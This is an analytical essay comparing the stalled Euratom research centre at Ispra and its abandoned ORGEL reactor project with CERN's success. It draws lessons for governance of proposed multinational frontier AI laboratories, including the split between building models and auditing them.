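# Why some multinational joint research laboratories stall, and what that means for joint frontier AI projects

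## What a joint laboratory is and how one can stall

A joint laboratory is a research centre that several governments fund and govern together. Western European governments founded two large ones in the 1950s. CERN, the particle physics laboratory in Geneva, came into legal existence in September 1954 and still leads its field. In July 1959 Italy agreed to hand over its new research centre at Ispra to Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which six countries had founded two years earlier to develop nuclear energy together. By 1969 Ispra had lost its main project, a reactor design called ORGEL, and the six governments could not agree on what the centre should do next.

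Five of the six (Belgium, France, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany) were also founding members of CERN. They ran CERN well and let the other laboratory drift in the same years, drawing partly on the same physicists and engineers, so the drift can't be explained simply by these governments being bad at working together.

The comparison matters again because governments now want joint laboratories for artificial intelligence, and their advisers use CERN as the model. CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), for instance, calls for a "CERN for AI" with CERN's independence and stability. On 2 December 2026 seven European countries launched a venture of this general kind, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), with more than a billion euros promised, according to Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026).

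### Two ways to share a laboratory

CERN, based in Geneva, is the standard example of an intergovernmental laboratory, one that member states control directly. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953, amended 1971) puts a council in charge, in which each state has one vote and up to two delegates. A simple majority settles most matters, but the budget needs two thirds of the states voting. Every three years the council sets each country's share of the contributions based on its recent national income, and it can cap any one country's share. The staff may not take instructions from any government. CERN's purpose is limited to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character" on high-energy particles, with no military work and with the results open to everyone.

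Euratom was a supranational body, meaning that its members had given some powers to an institution above them, the Commission. This was an executive of five people whose duty was to the Community as a whole, not to their own countries. Under the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), the Commission sets up the Joint Research Centre (JRC), of which Ispra became the largest part, and proposes what it should work on. The Council, made up of ministers from the member states, decides. A research programme can run for at most five years, and its funding must go through the Community's budget every year. In the 1960s France and West Germany each paid 30 per cent, Italy 23, Belgium 9.9, the Netherlands 6.9 and Luxembourg 0.2.

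Euratom's research was more exposed to national vetoes than CERN's, even though Euratom was the supranational organisation. The Council has to adopt Euratom's programmes unanimously, so Luxembourg, with its 0.2 per cent share, could legally have blocked all of them. At CERN, a minority of states can be outvoted on the budget and the laboratory continues its work.

### What counts as a stall

A joint laboratory stalls when it continues to exist and spend money without an agreed programme or a result that its members use. It has three signs: the members have no agreed multi-year programme, they have dropped the main project or leave its results unused, and they do their serious work on the subject at home. Other people can check for these signs, which helps keep "stalled" from becoming a label for any laboratory one dislikes.

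Euratom showed all three. The fullest account is Guzzetti's *A Brief History of European Union Research Policy* (1995), which is unflattering even though its publisher, the European Commission, had inherited Euratom. Euratom's second five-year programme ran out in 1967. The governments extended it instead of replacing it, and they did not adopt another multi-year programme until February 1973. They abandoned ORGEL in June 1969.

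The sign about work at home is harder to interpret, because even a healthy laboratory may account for a small share of total spending. Euratom's first research budget, 215 million units of account (then equal to US dollars), was less than a quarter of what the six governments were investing in the same fields themselves, and that was at the start, when hopes were highest. The kind of work members keep for themselves is a better sign. According to Guzzetti, the six governments left Euratom their most uncertain projects, and from the mid-1960s they pushed its research towards the topics furthest from the market.

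One sign alone is weak evidence that a laboratory has stalled. Laboratories sometimes wait a year for a new programme, and a good laboratory will cancel a bad project. The evidence is convincing when all three signs persist together for several years.

The closest scholarly work on this idea is Gray's *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), a study of international economic organisations since 1950. Gray counted an organisation as alive if it met at least once a year and made some progress towards its mandate, and as a "zombie" if it kept its offices open and stayed semi-regularly active but fell well short of its goals. About 52 per cent of the sample were alive, nearly 38 per cent were zombies and about 10 per cent were dead. If laboratories behave even roughly like these organisations, stalling is common, and far more common than closure. But they may not, because an idle secretariat in a few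 rented offices costs little, while a laboratory has reactors to maintain and specialists to pay. Members would probably notice a stalled laboratory sooner. The six Euratom governments did notice, but still took years to agree on a remedy.

Closure is different from a stall, and in the long run it is not rare. More than a third of the intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 have ceased to exist, according to *Death of international organizations*. That study covers two centuries and every kind of body, which probably explains much of the gap between its figure and Gray's 10 per cent. Ispra never closed, but it now belongs to the European Commission's in-house science service and does mostly different work. *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (Gray 2026) argues that an organisation that merely keeps meeting may preserve legal authority and institutional memory, which it can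 use when the politics change. A stall can therefore end, and the money spent during it is not necessarily all wasted.

A stall is also different from a scientific failure. Guzzetti judges that ORGEL was "probably technologically sound", but its backers could not show that it would be cheaper than reactors already on sale. Conversely, a physics laboratory can search for a particle and find nothing without stalling, because its members still learn what they wanted to know.

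### Why a reactor design was a prize

Some basic reactor physics helps explain what the six governments were fighting over. In nuclear fission, a heavy atom splits and releases energy as heat, which a power station turns into electricity. In fusion, light atoms join and also release energy. Nobody in the 1950s could build a fusion power station, although Euratom's early annual reports presented fusion as a coming fourth generation of reactors. Fusion research was later classed as basic plasma physics.

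The usual fuel for fission is uranium. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily, and enrichment raises that share. Enrichment plants are expensive and can also make material for bombs. Western Europe at the time depended on the United States for enriched uranium.

Most reactors also need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more atoms, and all power reactors need a coolant to carry the heat away. The choice of fuel limits these choices. Ordinary water (engineers call it "light" water) absorbs too many neutrons for natural uranium to sustain a reaction, so a country that wants to avoid enriched fuel has to use another moderator, usually graphite or heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen.

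Around 1965, two families of reactor were ready for the market. The American one burned enriched uranium and used light water as both moderator and coolant. The French and British one burned natural uranium, with graphite as moderator and gas as coolant. ORGEL combined natural uranium and heavy water with an organic liquid coolant, so it belonged to neither family. The fast breeder, which has no moderator and makes more fissile material than it consumes, was further from market, but most European planners expected it to become the main type of reactor.

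A reactor line, or *filière* in French, is a family of reactors built on one design. An electricity company that chose a line also committed itself for decades to a fuel supply, a set of component makers and a body of engineering experience. The firms that built the first few stations were well placed to sell the next ones at home and abroad. In Guzzetti's view, France worked on natural uranium almost entirely for a political reason, to stay independent of the United States. Planners also hoped that nuclear power would do for industry what steam had once done. A joint decision about reactor design was therefore a decision about whose industry would get the business, and the quarrel became known as the *guerre des filières*, or war of the reactor lines. CERN's accelerators raised no comparable issue, because electricity companies were not going to buy them.

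### Building frontier AI and auditing it

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give a measurable definition in *Frontier AI Auditing*: models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of capability tests. They use capability rather than computing power or spending because they consider it more closely related to the risk.

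A laboratory therefore has to keep improving its models to stay at the frontier. This is awkward for governments because the frontier can move while they are still setting up the laboratory. CERN's convention opened for signature in July 1953 and came into force almost fifteen months later. If a joint AI laboratory took as long, a model that matched the world's best when the convention opened for signature, and was not improved afterward, would on this definition have fallen behind the frontier before the laboratory legally existed.

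A joint AI laboratory could build frontier models or audit models that others build. Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes a laboratory of the first kind, under the ultimate control of its member countries. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes an early version of this distinction. It lists a "joint AI megaproject" among the ways to influence which systems get built and by whom, and separately lists an international registry of AI chips and compulsory reports on large training runs as ways to see what others are doing, though counting chips falls far short of examining a model.

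An audit here means an outside body's examination of an AI model and its developer's safeguards, with access that the public lacks. This access distinguishes an audit from ordinary testing. Anyone can question a public chatbot, but an auditor may also need to see the model's internals, training records and minutes of safety decisions, and to interview staff. Brundage and colleagues distinguish two activities within an audit. Verification checks whether a particular claim is true, such as a company's statement of how much computing power it used. Evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation running it, which in an audit means comparing them with a standard. They use "assessment" for either or both, with or without inside access.

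They propose private auditors, both for-profit and non-profit, partly so that the public need not rely entirely on governments for expertise. Governments would own an intergovernmental auditor, so it seems harder for such an auditor to meet one of their conditions, freedom from political influence.

What the members have to divide depends on whether the laboratory builds models or audits them. A builder produces a model that somebody can sell or put to military use, so members will care who gets it, where the computers are and which firms win the contracts. An auditor produces findings about other people's models. National interests still matter here, because those findings can do a company serious harm and a government may want to shield its own firms from them. One reason to keep the two jobs apart is that a laboratory doing both would be inspecting its competitors or itself.

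### Three suspected causes and very few cases

Three explanations for Ispra's stall come up repeatedly. The first is an unclear mission. Guzzetti describes Euratom as "an empty box" that its founders expected the nuclear age to fill, and within about two years its aims had shrunk from launching an industrial revolution to running research. The second is commercial stakes, since the laboratory was working on something that companies would sell. The third is national industrial interests, since some members already had their own programmes and favoured firms to protect from the joint project.

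The last two explanations are easy to confuse, but a product may be very valuable before any member has a firm that makes it. The explanations also call for different remedies. A better charter would have prevented the damage if the cause was an unclear mission, but not if it was commercial stakes, in which case the remedy is to keep joint work away from the market. If the cause was national industry, timing matters most, and a joint project might thrive until its members' own firms catch up with it.

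Comparing CERN with Ispra cannot show which of these explanations is right, because Ispra had all three suspected causes and CERN had, to a first approximation, none. Each cause can be present or absent, which makes eight possible combinations, and learning which cause matters would require cases among the other six. The lack of such cases is the main weakness of the whole subject, and more detail about the same two laboratories will not fix it.

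Other kinds of evidence fill some of the gaps, but each has limits. Theory about how governments share costs and benefits can explain why a member would hold back, but it cannot show that any particular member did. Comparisons between projects inside one organisation have the great advantage of keeping the treaty and most of the members constant. But governments choose which projects to run jointly and which to make optional, so the projects differed before anyone started work. Joint ventures in other technologies add cases, though an aircraft programme with a customer waiting is only loosely comparable to a research centre, and historians write more about the ventures that survived. The AI plans are the most direct evidence about AI but also the thinnest, since nearly all of it is about what the planners intend. EFAI, for example, has had a launch and has a list of founding countries and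 a sum of money, but no research programme that anyone could yet check for a stall.

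## What happened at Ispra, 1957 to 1973

Euratom was originally meant to do much more than run laboratories. In 1956 a committee under Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister, proposed that the six countries build a nuclear industry together, starting with one plant to enrich uranium and another to reprocess used fuel. The United States then offered to supply all the enriched uranium Europe might need, and Louis Armand, a French engineer who became Euratom's first president, asked why Europe should pay for an enrichment plant before it had power stations to use the fuel. The six dropped the enrichment plant, and a separate agency with more members took on the reprocessing.

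The Suez crisis of 1956 interrupted Europe's oil supply, and in May 1957 Armand and two colleagues, the "three wise men", called for 15 million kilowatts of nuclear capacity within ten years. They thought reactors were past the laboratory stage and the remaining work was engineering. In November 1958 Euratom agreed with the United States to build stations of American design with a total capacity of about one million kilowatts, most of them by the end of 1963. In 1968, according to Guzzetti, the six countries had 17 working stations with a combined capacity of 2.2 million kilowatts. That was about a seventh of what the wise men had forecast for 1967.

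The Suez scare had hidden a longer trend towards more oil at lower prices. By 1961 Euratom conceded in its annual report that conventional energy was abundant, and it proposed putting more weight on research until nuclear power could compete. France and West Germany supported this because they were already building nuclear industries at home, but the smaller countries objected because they had joined Euratom to get an industry. The change went ahead in 1962 under a new president, Pierre Châtenet, a supporter of Charles de Gaulle. De Gaulle had refused to renew the term of Châtenet's predecessor, Étienne Hirsch, after a dispute about inspecting French nuclear sites. Euratom therefore became a research organisation largely because its other plans had failed, and the members that most wanted the change, France and West Germany, were the two that least needed a joint laboratory.

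### A half-built centre near Lake Maggiore

Jules Guéron, a French chemist who became Euratom's director of research in January 1958, wanted to set up a single large research centre quickly. *Nuclear Settlers in a European Land?* (Gerlini, 2024) traces the search for a site through Euratom's archives. Guéron preferred to take over an existing national laboratory because this would save time and scarce specialists. He also thought a government that gave up a working laboratory would be far more committed than one that promised to help develop an empty field.

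He first tried Grenoble, in France. The talks looked promising until de Gaulle, who disliked supranational bodies, returned to power in June 1958. Francis Perrin, the French high commissioner for atomic energy, broke them off in 1959. Guéron and Hirsch then asked for the centre at Karlsruhe. The German authorities declined, reportedly because they were having enough trouble making the centre German, and offered room for a smaller specialised institute instead. Belgium cared more about getting the Communities' headquarters. That left Italy, whose state nuclear agency had been building a centre at Ispra since 1957. Guéron described the choice as "faute de mieux", for want of anything better.

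Italy was giving up its only nuclear research centre, which took 40 per cent of the national nuclear budget, and most of the Italian press opposed the transfer. Hirsch signed the agreement in July 1959, but the Italian parliament took another year to ratify it, and the formal handover came only in March 1961. The newcomers found no chairs because the departing Italian staff had taken the furniture. Italy had promised 400 flats by May 1961 and 1,500 by the end of that year but did not deliver them, and many newcomers lived in hotels. Some of this comes from a self-published collection of staff memories, which may exaggerate the hardship, but the dates alone show how slow the start was. Serious research could not begin until mid-1961, three and a half years into a five-year programme.

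Ispra had 960 employees by the end of 1961, more than the 800 planned, and the JRC as a whole had 1,466 scientific and technical staff. The rest worked at Karlsruhe, Geel in Belgium and Petten in the Netherlands, where the host countries had provided sites for smaller establishments. France provided no site. The six governments had spread the centre over four countries, although Guéron had warned in 1958 against spreading it too thin.

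The first programme, from 1958 to 1962, had a budget of 215 million units of account. Of this, 66 million was for laboratories and equipment, 60 million for prototype reactors, 46.6 million for outside contracts, 34.4 million for a reactor to test materials, and 8 million for information and training. Most of the spending came after mid-1960.

The research staff wanted much more money for the second programme, from 1963 to 1967. Guéron and Leny (1962), in *Euratom's Research Activities*, a paper for a nuclear congress in New York, put the need at 480 million dollars. The Council approved 425 million, on top of 20.5 million that Euratom had not spent in the first programme. It split the money among 18 budget lines. Ispra received 75 million, fast reactors 73 million, ORGEL 57 million, fusion and high-temperature gas reactors 31 million each, and the other 13 lines less than 30 million each.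 The JRC was to grow from about 1,500 staff at the start of 1963 to 2,530 five years later. Recruiting was hard even with generous pay, mainly because scientists thought a national laboratory offered a safer career.

### Why Euratom chose ORGEL

ORGEL took its name from *organique* and *eau lourde*, French for "organic" and "heavy water". *The ORGEL Project* (Leny and Orlowski, 1971) is the most detailed account. Leny and Orlowski were the project's director and deputy director and wrote after it had ended, so they had some reason to blame other people. But they also reprint the paper in which the Commission explained its choice to the Council in 1959, when the project had no record to defend.

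The Commission chose its reactor design by elimination. Euratom's work had to complement the national programmes, and its whole five-year budget was about the size of France's nuclear budget for one year. Enriched uranium was available on economic terms only through the American agreement, so the fuel had to be natural uranium. France already had a vigorous programme on graphite reactors, which left heavy water as the moderator. Canada and West Germany were studying heavy-water reactors that also used heavy water as the coolant, and France was designing one cooled by gas. That left an organic liquid as the coolant, which French researchers had looked at but no member was developing seriously.

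The Commission had first tried a more ambitious plan, in which the countries already working on heavy water would agree on one version and develop it together. Leny and Orlowski think that this could have changed the future of heavy-water reactors and of Euratom, but the attempt failed. Euratom was left with a design that had no direct rival inside the Community, but also no company that had already invested in it. France approved, but West German industry argued that a publicly funded body had no right to develop power reactors at all, and the West German government, at first reserved, came to oppose the project over the years.

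### How the reactor was supposed to work

In an ORGEL reactor, tubes containing the uranium fuel pass through a tank of heavy water, the moderator. A mixture of organic compounds called polyphenyls flows through the tubes past the fuel, leaves at around 400°C and gives up its heat to make steam.

Heavy water could do both jobs, but it needs high pressure to stay liquid at those temperatures, which makes leaks harder to prevent. The organic liquid needs less than 20 atmospheres. It also picks up little radioactivity, so the designers hoped to use aluminium, mild steel and the ordinary techniques of the oil industry, which would have made the station cheaper to build.

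The organic liquid also had drawbacks. It is solid below about 80°C, so the pipes need heating before it will flow. It also contains hydrogen, which absorbs neutrons, and a natural uranium reactor has very few to spare. So the designers had to use as little of the liquid as possible and pack the fuel rods almost against one another. In one early design, a 2 per cent swelling of the fuel would have closed off a fifth of the space for the coolant. The best materials for these conditions were uranium carbide for the fuel and a sintered aluminium powder for its cladding, but neither was an established industrial product in 1959.

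The work was to go in stages. ECO, a small reactor running at almost no power, would measure how neutrons behaved in various arrangements of fuel and heavy water. ESSOR, a much larger test reactor, would run full-size fuel channels in realistic conditions. It had twelve central positions for test channels, surrounded by a ring of enriched uranium that supplied the neutrons. A prototype power station would follow by the end of the 1960s, and European companies would then build commercial ones.

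Guéron and Leny estimated in 1962 that taking a new family of reactors from first experiment to industrial model could cost 400 million dollars, nearly the entire budget of the second programme. ORGEL's share of that budget was 57 million. The governments had therefore agreed to pay for the tests without deciding who would pay for the power station.

### Three lost years

The engineers knew from the first studies in October 1959 that they needed somewhere to test fuel, but the Commission did not decide to build ESSOR until October 1962. In between, it asked individual companies for tenders, decided that a job this size should go to firms from several countries, waited for them to form consortia, and then commissioned further studies comparing ESSOR with cheaper equipment inside existing reactors. A Franco-German consortium won the design work.

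ESSOR started its first chain reaction on 19 March 1967, within 20 days of the date the planners had set in 1962, but it did not reach full power until 19 June 1969. The Commission had not provided enough people to operate it, and from 1967 the governments capped Euratom's staff. Contract prices had also risen, and the project had to pay the difference with money set aside for starting up the reactor.

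Some of the delay came from budget rules that didn't suit construction. A construction project has to commit most of its money soon after the decision to build, but the Council's budget experts wanted each year's spending to stay close to a fifth of the five-year total. From 1961 the member states also wanted a "fair return" on each project, meaning that each state should get back in contracts about what it paid in. Awarding contracts became very slow. From 1964 the project's outside research contracts shrank every year until they stopped. Leny and Orlowski estimate that ESSOR lost at least three years to various kinds of resistance.

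A Dutch company was supposed to finish ECO in 22.5 months, but after about 40 the Commission took over the unfinished reactor. It started up in December 1965, too late to become the shared European facility Euratom had intended. France had already built another reactor of its own for the same kind of work. Leny and Orlowski admit that ORGEL had not strictly needed ECO. Euratom built it partly to give Ispra equipment and a reason to work on the project.

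Ispra never became a single-purpose laboratory. At the peak, in 1965 and 1966, a little over 400 people were working on ORGEL, about 35 per cent of the staff, and some of the laboratories preferred more general research. The project cost at most 150 million units of account over ten years, including staff. ESSOR accounted for 45 million of that and ECO for 5 million.

### The council of May 1965

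The crisis began with inflation. By 1964 prices had risen so much that the second programme's budget no longer covered the promised work, and the Commission asked for another 50 million units of account. When the Council met in May 1965, the governments sent their foreign ministers instead of the usual science ministers, and the foreign ministers argued about what Euratom was for.

France complained that Euratom was wasting money on too many minor projects, that it was awarding contracts and placing laboratories to satisfy the demand for fair return, and that it had put up a weak defence against American companies. The second complaint was reasonable, although France had itself refused to provide the single large centre that Guéron wanted. Belgium and West Germany agreed that there were too many projects, and the three countries proposed a shorter list consisting of ORGEL-type reactors, fast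 reactors and fusion.

The member states disagreed on how to build a nuclear industry. West Germany objected to French-style state control and wanted companies to take the lead. Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg wanted Euratom to promote rapid construction of American reactors, which were then the cheapest on the market. France could not accept that because it was backing its own natural uranium reactors. Belgium, which sided with France on the research programme, therefore opposed it on which reactors to build.

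The Commission tried to stay out of this quarrel. In 1966 it declared that gas-graphite and light water reactors were at a similar stage and had similar prospects. In Guzzetti's view, this neither helped anyone choose between them nor improved the Commission's standing as an independent voice.

The ministers eventually compromised by raising the budget from 425 million to 430.5 million, which gave the Commission 5.5 million of the 50 million it had asked for. They also moved 34.8 million from other projects to Ispra, for ORGEL, fast reactors and fusion. Italy could present this as a success. But the governments now had to approve spending month by month, a system the French called *douzièmes provisoires* (provisional twelfths), and Euratom could not start anything new under it. Leny and Orlowski record that 1965, 1966 and 1967 all began this way because the budget talks had overrun.

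ORGEL came out of the crisis with more money and a place on the shortlist of the two largest members. But by then it needed a commitment to build a prototype, and no government had made one.

### The American offer and the single bid

In September 1964 Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, visited Brussels and proposed that the ORGEL team collaborate with its American counterpart. The Americans had just started their own organic-cooled heavy-water project, with a first-year budget equivalent to 20 million units of account, and Seaborg acknowledged that ORGEL was ahead. Euratom took five months to send a provisional reply. The Euratom Commission put a draft agreement to the member states on 4 May 1965, and they argued over it for 22 months, until the Americans cancelled their project in March 1967.

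Guzzetti blames France, which did not want to hand Europe's lead in heavy-water technology to American competitors. Leny and Orlowski say only that the member states could not agree, but they were writing an official report for the Commission and may have preferred not to name a government. Guzzetti's account also fits what France said in the Council that month about Euratom's weakness towards American industry.

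In October 1965 Euratom invited companies, electricity producers and research centres from the six countries to Ispra to hear about ORGEL in detail. Leny and Orlowski remember a "strongly positive" impression, especially of a new version with slightly enriched fuel. Guzzetti stresses that the companies had made their main investment decisions years earlier and would have switched only for an obvious saving. Both accounts can be true, because a company could be impressed by the design without expecting it to save enough to justify switching. No industrial partner came forward, and the Germans responded that the claims would be more believable if industry supported them.

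The Commission then tried to buy that support by offering companies a premium for a detailed design and price for a 250-megawatt prototype. When the competition opened in July 1967, only one group entered, the consortium that had built ESSOR, now with some Belgian, Dutch and Luxembourg suppliers. It delivered its design on 31 December 1968. The construction price was fair for a prototype, but the electricity would have cost more than power from a large station of a proven type. The fuel was expensive because nobody was making it in quantity. The design also used uranium enriched to 1.28 per cent, although Euratom had picked ORGEL because it could run on natural uranium.

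By then the governments had mostly lost interest. Italy was planning its own small heavy-water reactor, Cirene, cooled by boiling light water, and Belgium had officially said it did not want heavy-water reactors. On 20 December 1968, eleven days before the bid arrived, the Council ruled out starting up the organic cooling circuits in ESSOR. When ESSOR finally reached full power the following June, its only test circuit was the one for Cirene. ORGEL ended on 30 June 1969, before its purpose-built test reactor had tested any ORGEL fuel.

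The sources also disagree about who ended ORGEL. Guzzetti says that the Council officially abandoned the project. Leny and Orlowski say that the Commission decided not to propose a prototype, and they regret the lack of wider debate. Their account would mean that ministers never had to vote against ORGEL.

### Four years of renewals

The second programme had run out at the end of 1967, eighteen months before ORGEL ended. The executives of the three European Communities had merged in July 1967, and the governments decided to put off a new multi-year programme until they had worked out where nuclear research belonged in a wider science policy. They extended the old programme for 1968 and then continued with annual ones. In October 1968 the Commission told the Council that Euratom had achieved very few of its treaty's aims.

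In 1970 Altiero Spinelli, an Italian federalist, became the commissioner responsible for the JRC. Karlsruhe and Geel had specialised work to continue with, but Ispra and Petten had no real projects. Spinelli wanted staff contracts that would let managers move researchers according to ability, or dismiss them. The staff at Ispra believed he meant to dissolve the JRC, and they went on strike from 26 November to 7 December 1970. A few days later Spinelli went to Ispra and told them that the JRC had already been dying, and that anyone who wanted it dead could have left it alone.

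The Commission then drew up a three-year plan, under which it would have closed ESSOR for good, hired 100 people and cut back the optional programmes, which only the interested members paid for. The Council discussed the plan on 6 December 1971 from ten in the morning until half past midnight. Most of what is known about the meeting comes from Spinelli, who was hardly neutral, but his account explains unusually clearly how the deadlock worked.

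Four delegations supported the plan. Italy argued hard for ESSOR but seemed ready to join them. France wanted a much smaller common programme, with Karlsruhe at full strength, Geel at 80 per cent, Ispra at 12 per cent and Petten closed. Members that wanted more, chiefly West Germany, would pay for it through optional programmes. France also wanted to divide wages, buildings and other fixed costs among the programmes. These costs made up nearly 80 per cent of the JRC's budget, so dividing them this way would have shifted much of the cost to France's partners. West Germany refused. Spinelli would not accept a one-year programme in place of the three-year plan.

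Somebody then asked what would happen if there was no programme. Spinelli answered that the Commission would still have to pay the staff and maintain the buildings. The French representative realised that France would then pay more than under almost any programme, and argued that the Commission would have to dismiss everyone. But only the Council could do that. The treaty made no provision for closing the JRC, and Italy and the other host countries wanted to keep their establishments, so the members could not agree to stop paying for Ispra even while they disagreed about what it should do.

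On 20 December the governments renewed the previous year's programme. Spinelli called this pointless, because that programme was itself a renewal of the one from three years before. The new version included a few non-nuclear projects. Spinelli had resisted an attempt to cut staff, arguing that if the Council kept useless projects, it should keep the people too. On 5 February 1973 the governments finally agreed on a four-year programme, which moved the JRC away from developing reactors and towards safety and public services.

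### Oil, light water or the governments

Historians usually credit Euratom with success only in fusion and radiation biology, which Guzzetti calls ungenerous. In Guzzetti's view, the work in chemistry and metallurgy also produced useful results, but it shared the bad reputation of the failed reactor projects because it was so closely tied to them. Guzzetti admits that this is an impression, since the Community did not regularly evaluate its own research until the 1980s. The history of ORGEL gives it some support. The American project bought large quantities of the aluminium material that an Italian company had developed under an ORGEL contract, and Italy used ESSOR for Cirene. Euratom's reactor research was therefore not worthless, although Ispra still stalled.

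It is harder to say why Ispra stalled. *The causes of the failure*, a short account from CVCE, a Luxembourg research centre on European integration, lists nearly every possible cause: conflicting national aims, rival reactor lines, members' demands for a fair return on their contributions, and the fading fear of an oil shortage. Most of these causes were real, but they explain different parts of what happened.

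Cheap oil explains why the six countries built so little nuclear capacity in the first ten years, and probably why Euratom lost its political urgency, but it does not explain the end of ORGEL. By October 1969, light water reactors in operation, under construction or on order worldwide totalled about 82 million kilowatts. Electricity companies were buying many nuclear power stations, but they did not want ORGEL.

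The success of light water is the best explanation for that. By 1965 light water reactors had been on sale for several years, and electricity producers demanded stronger guarantees for any new type. The American project is the most useful comparison because it developed the same kind of reactor as ORGEL under a single government, with no Council and no fair return. The Americans dropped it in less than three years despite excellent technical results. They cited the budget, and the boom in light water orders was also leaving them short of reactor engineers. France then gave up its own natural uranium line in 1969 because it was too expensive. If a national programme with de Gaulle's support could not compete with light water, ORGEL would probably have failed too, even if it had not lost the three years.

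Canada is the exception. Its CANDU reactors, which used heavy water as both moderator and coolant, totalled about 6 million kilowatts by 1969, including those under construction or decided on. A line of heavy-water reactors could survive if a country committed to buying them, but no member of Euratom ever did that for ORGEL.

But light water reactors cannot explain why the Council let the second programme lapse in 1967, when ORGEL was still under way, or why it took until 1973 to give Ispra other work. The governments were responsible for those failures, as well as for the 22 months of argument over the American offer and much of the delay to ESSOR. National industrial interests account for a good part of this. France was protecting its technology from American competitors, West Germany did not want a public body developing power reactors, and Italy had turned to Cirene. But in May 1965 France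 and West Germany both put ORGEL-type reactors on their shortlist, which suggests they were not trying to end the project. They seem to have been willing to pay for research on ORGEL but not to build it.

An unclear mission only partly explains what happened at Ispra. ORGEL's purpose was clear from 1960, when Euratom defined it as all the studies needed before building a prototype. Euratom's own purpose was much less clear, which mattered most after ORGEL ended. A laboratory with a settled mission can lose a project and start another, but in 1969 Ispra had a new test reactor and a large staff, and the six governments had never agreed on what the centre was for apart from ORGEL.

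## Why CERN kept going

CERN's founders decided to build a particle accelerator before they had a site or a permanent treaty. The machine would drive protons to very high speeds and fire them at a target so that physicists could study the collisions, and the founders wanted it to be the most powerful in the world. Euratom, by contrast, already had a treaty and a research budget when it picked ORGEL by elimination.

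### One machine and no reactor

The idea came from physicists who had learned to work with diplomats while advising the United Nations on the control of atomic energy. In *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* (1961), Lew Kowarski, one of the founders, writes that governments were ready to spend money on atomic energy but wanted to keep it secret and national. The solution, he says, was to choose a field separate from uranium fission but close enough that joint successes would help the national programmes. High-energy physics was the obvious candidate.

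In June 1950 Isidor Rabi, an American Nobel laureate, proposed regional laboratories at a meeting of UNESCO, the UN body for education and science, in Florence. His model was Brookhaven in New York State, which nine universities funded together. Brookhaven was building both an accelerator and a research reactor, and many Europeans assumed that their laboratory would have both too. Rabi insisted on leaving out the reactor. *I. I. Rabi and the Birth of CERN* (Krige, 2004) explains that he believed a reactor would divide the members, because each would put its national interest and its own atomic dealings with the United States first. A reactor would also have excluded West Germany, where the occupying powers had banned reactor building. The French were nevertheless promoting one, Krige writes in a reply to readers in *CERN's early history revisited* (Physics Today).

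Guzzetti also thinks the governments would probably never have agreed on a reactor. Euratom's later experience supports this, since its members agreed to study ORGEL but never to build it.

Pierre Auger, the French physicist who ran UNESCO's science department, then recruited a board of expert advisers. He chose them as individuals instead of asking governments to appoint representatives. In May 1951 they suggested building two machines: an accelerator second to none, and a smaller one of a proven type so that experiments could start early. They also proposed a provisional organisation that would spend 12 to 18 months on planning and cost at most $250,000. Eleven governments signed the agreement in February 1952, and because the sum was small, enough of them ratified it within three months for it to take effect. By the time the members signed the permanent convention in July 1953, they had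 detailed plans, a site near Geneva and a seven-year cost estimate of 130 million Swiss francs.

CERN's managers began excavation in May 1954 without waiting for the parliaments to finish ratifying the convention, which took effect four months later. By that September CERN had a staff of 120, and it completed its large accelerator, the Proton Synchrotron, in November 1959. At Ispra, serious research could not begin until mid-1961.

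Kowarski credits this head start to a sharply defined goal, scientists' involvement throughout the planning, and the cheap first stage. He was a founder praising his own side's methods, and he wrote before CERN had faced a serious dispute. But the cheap first stage clearly helped, because it let governments see a detailed plan before they committed large sums.

Ratification was still uncertain in some countries, and France was the most delicate case. On 30 August 1954 the French National Assembly rejected the European Defence Community, a plan for a joint European army, and CERN's convention came up the following month. CERN's supporters stopped talking about Europe and told the Assembly that CERN had nothing to do with the army, the Cold War or atomic bombs, and was simply a laboratory "which France would find hard put to build on her own". The Assembly ratified the convention. Nobody could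 have argued that France would struggle to build Ispra alone, since its own nuclear programme was far larger than Euratom's.

### How the Convention weakens a veto

Limiting CERN to fundamental research does the most to reduce a member's incentive to block its work. CERN has no product to sell, so a government has no reason to delay an experiment to protect a company at home.

Because CERN must publish its results, no member can keep them for itself or needs to worry that another will. Countries that pay nothing can read the results too, but the convention partly makes up for this by barring a member from any activity it has not helped to fund. That restriction matters because physicists want time on the machine, and reading other people's papers is a poor substitute.

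The ban on military work removed the main reason for secrecy and made it easier for West Germany, neutral Sweden and Switzerland, and communist Yugoslavia to join the same laboratory as Britain and France. Members may still withhold information on security grounds, so joining did not open their own atomic programmes to inspection.

The rules on money and voting were originally even less favourable to a government trying to block a decision than they are today. Under the 1953 text of CERN's convention, Britain and France each initially owed 23.84 per cent of the contributions, West Germany 17.7, Italy 10.2 and Greece just under 1. After 1956 no country had to pay more than a quarter of the basic programme's cost. A government could not hold up the yearly budget to bargain for a smaller share, because the council set the shares in a separate vote.

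CERN needed only a simple majority to pass its budget. The seven smallest contributors among the twelve founding members, who together paid 19.4 per cent, could legally have outvoted the five that paid the rest. Euratom's programmes, by contrast, needed unanimity. CERN's members later decided that their rule was too generous and raised the threshold to two thirds from 1971. But they gave no member a veto, although Europe's space organisations had adopted stricter rules in the early 1960s (Pestre 1992, *The difficult decision, taken in the 1960s, to construct a 3-400GeV proton*).

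The larger countries were protected instead by their right to leave. Once the convention had been in force for seven years, any member could withdraw by giving notice. Under the original terms, notice given before October took effect at the end of that year. An outvoted country could therefore stop paying, but it could not prevent the others from continuing.

The split between basic and optional work let a reluctant member decline a new project without blocking it. In 1953 the basic programme consisted of the laboratory, its two accelerators and some general cooperation, and every member paid for it. A further project, called a supplementary programme, needed the approval of two thirds of all members, but only those that agreed to contribute had to pay, and in general only they could vote on how it was run. Because staying out cost nothing, a government that disliked a project had little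 to gain by opposing it.

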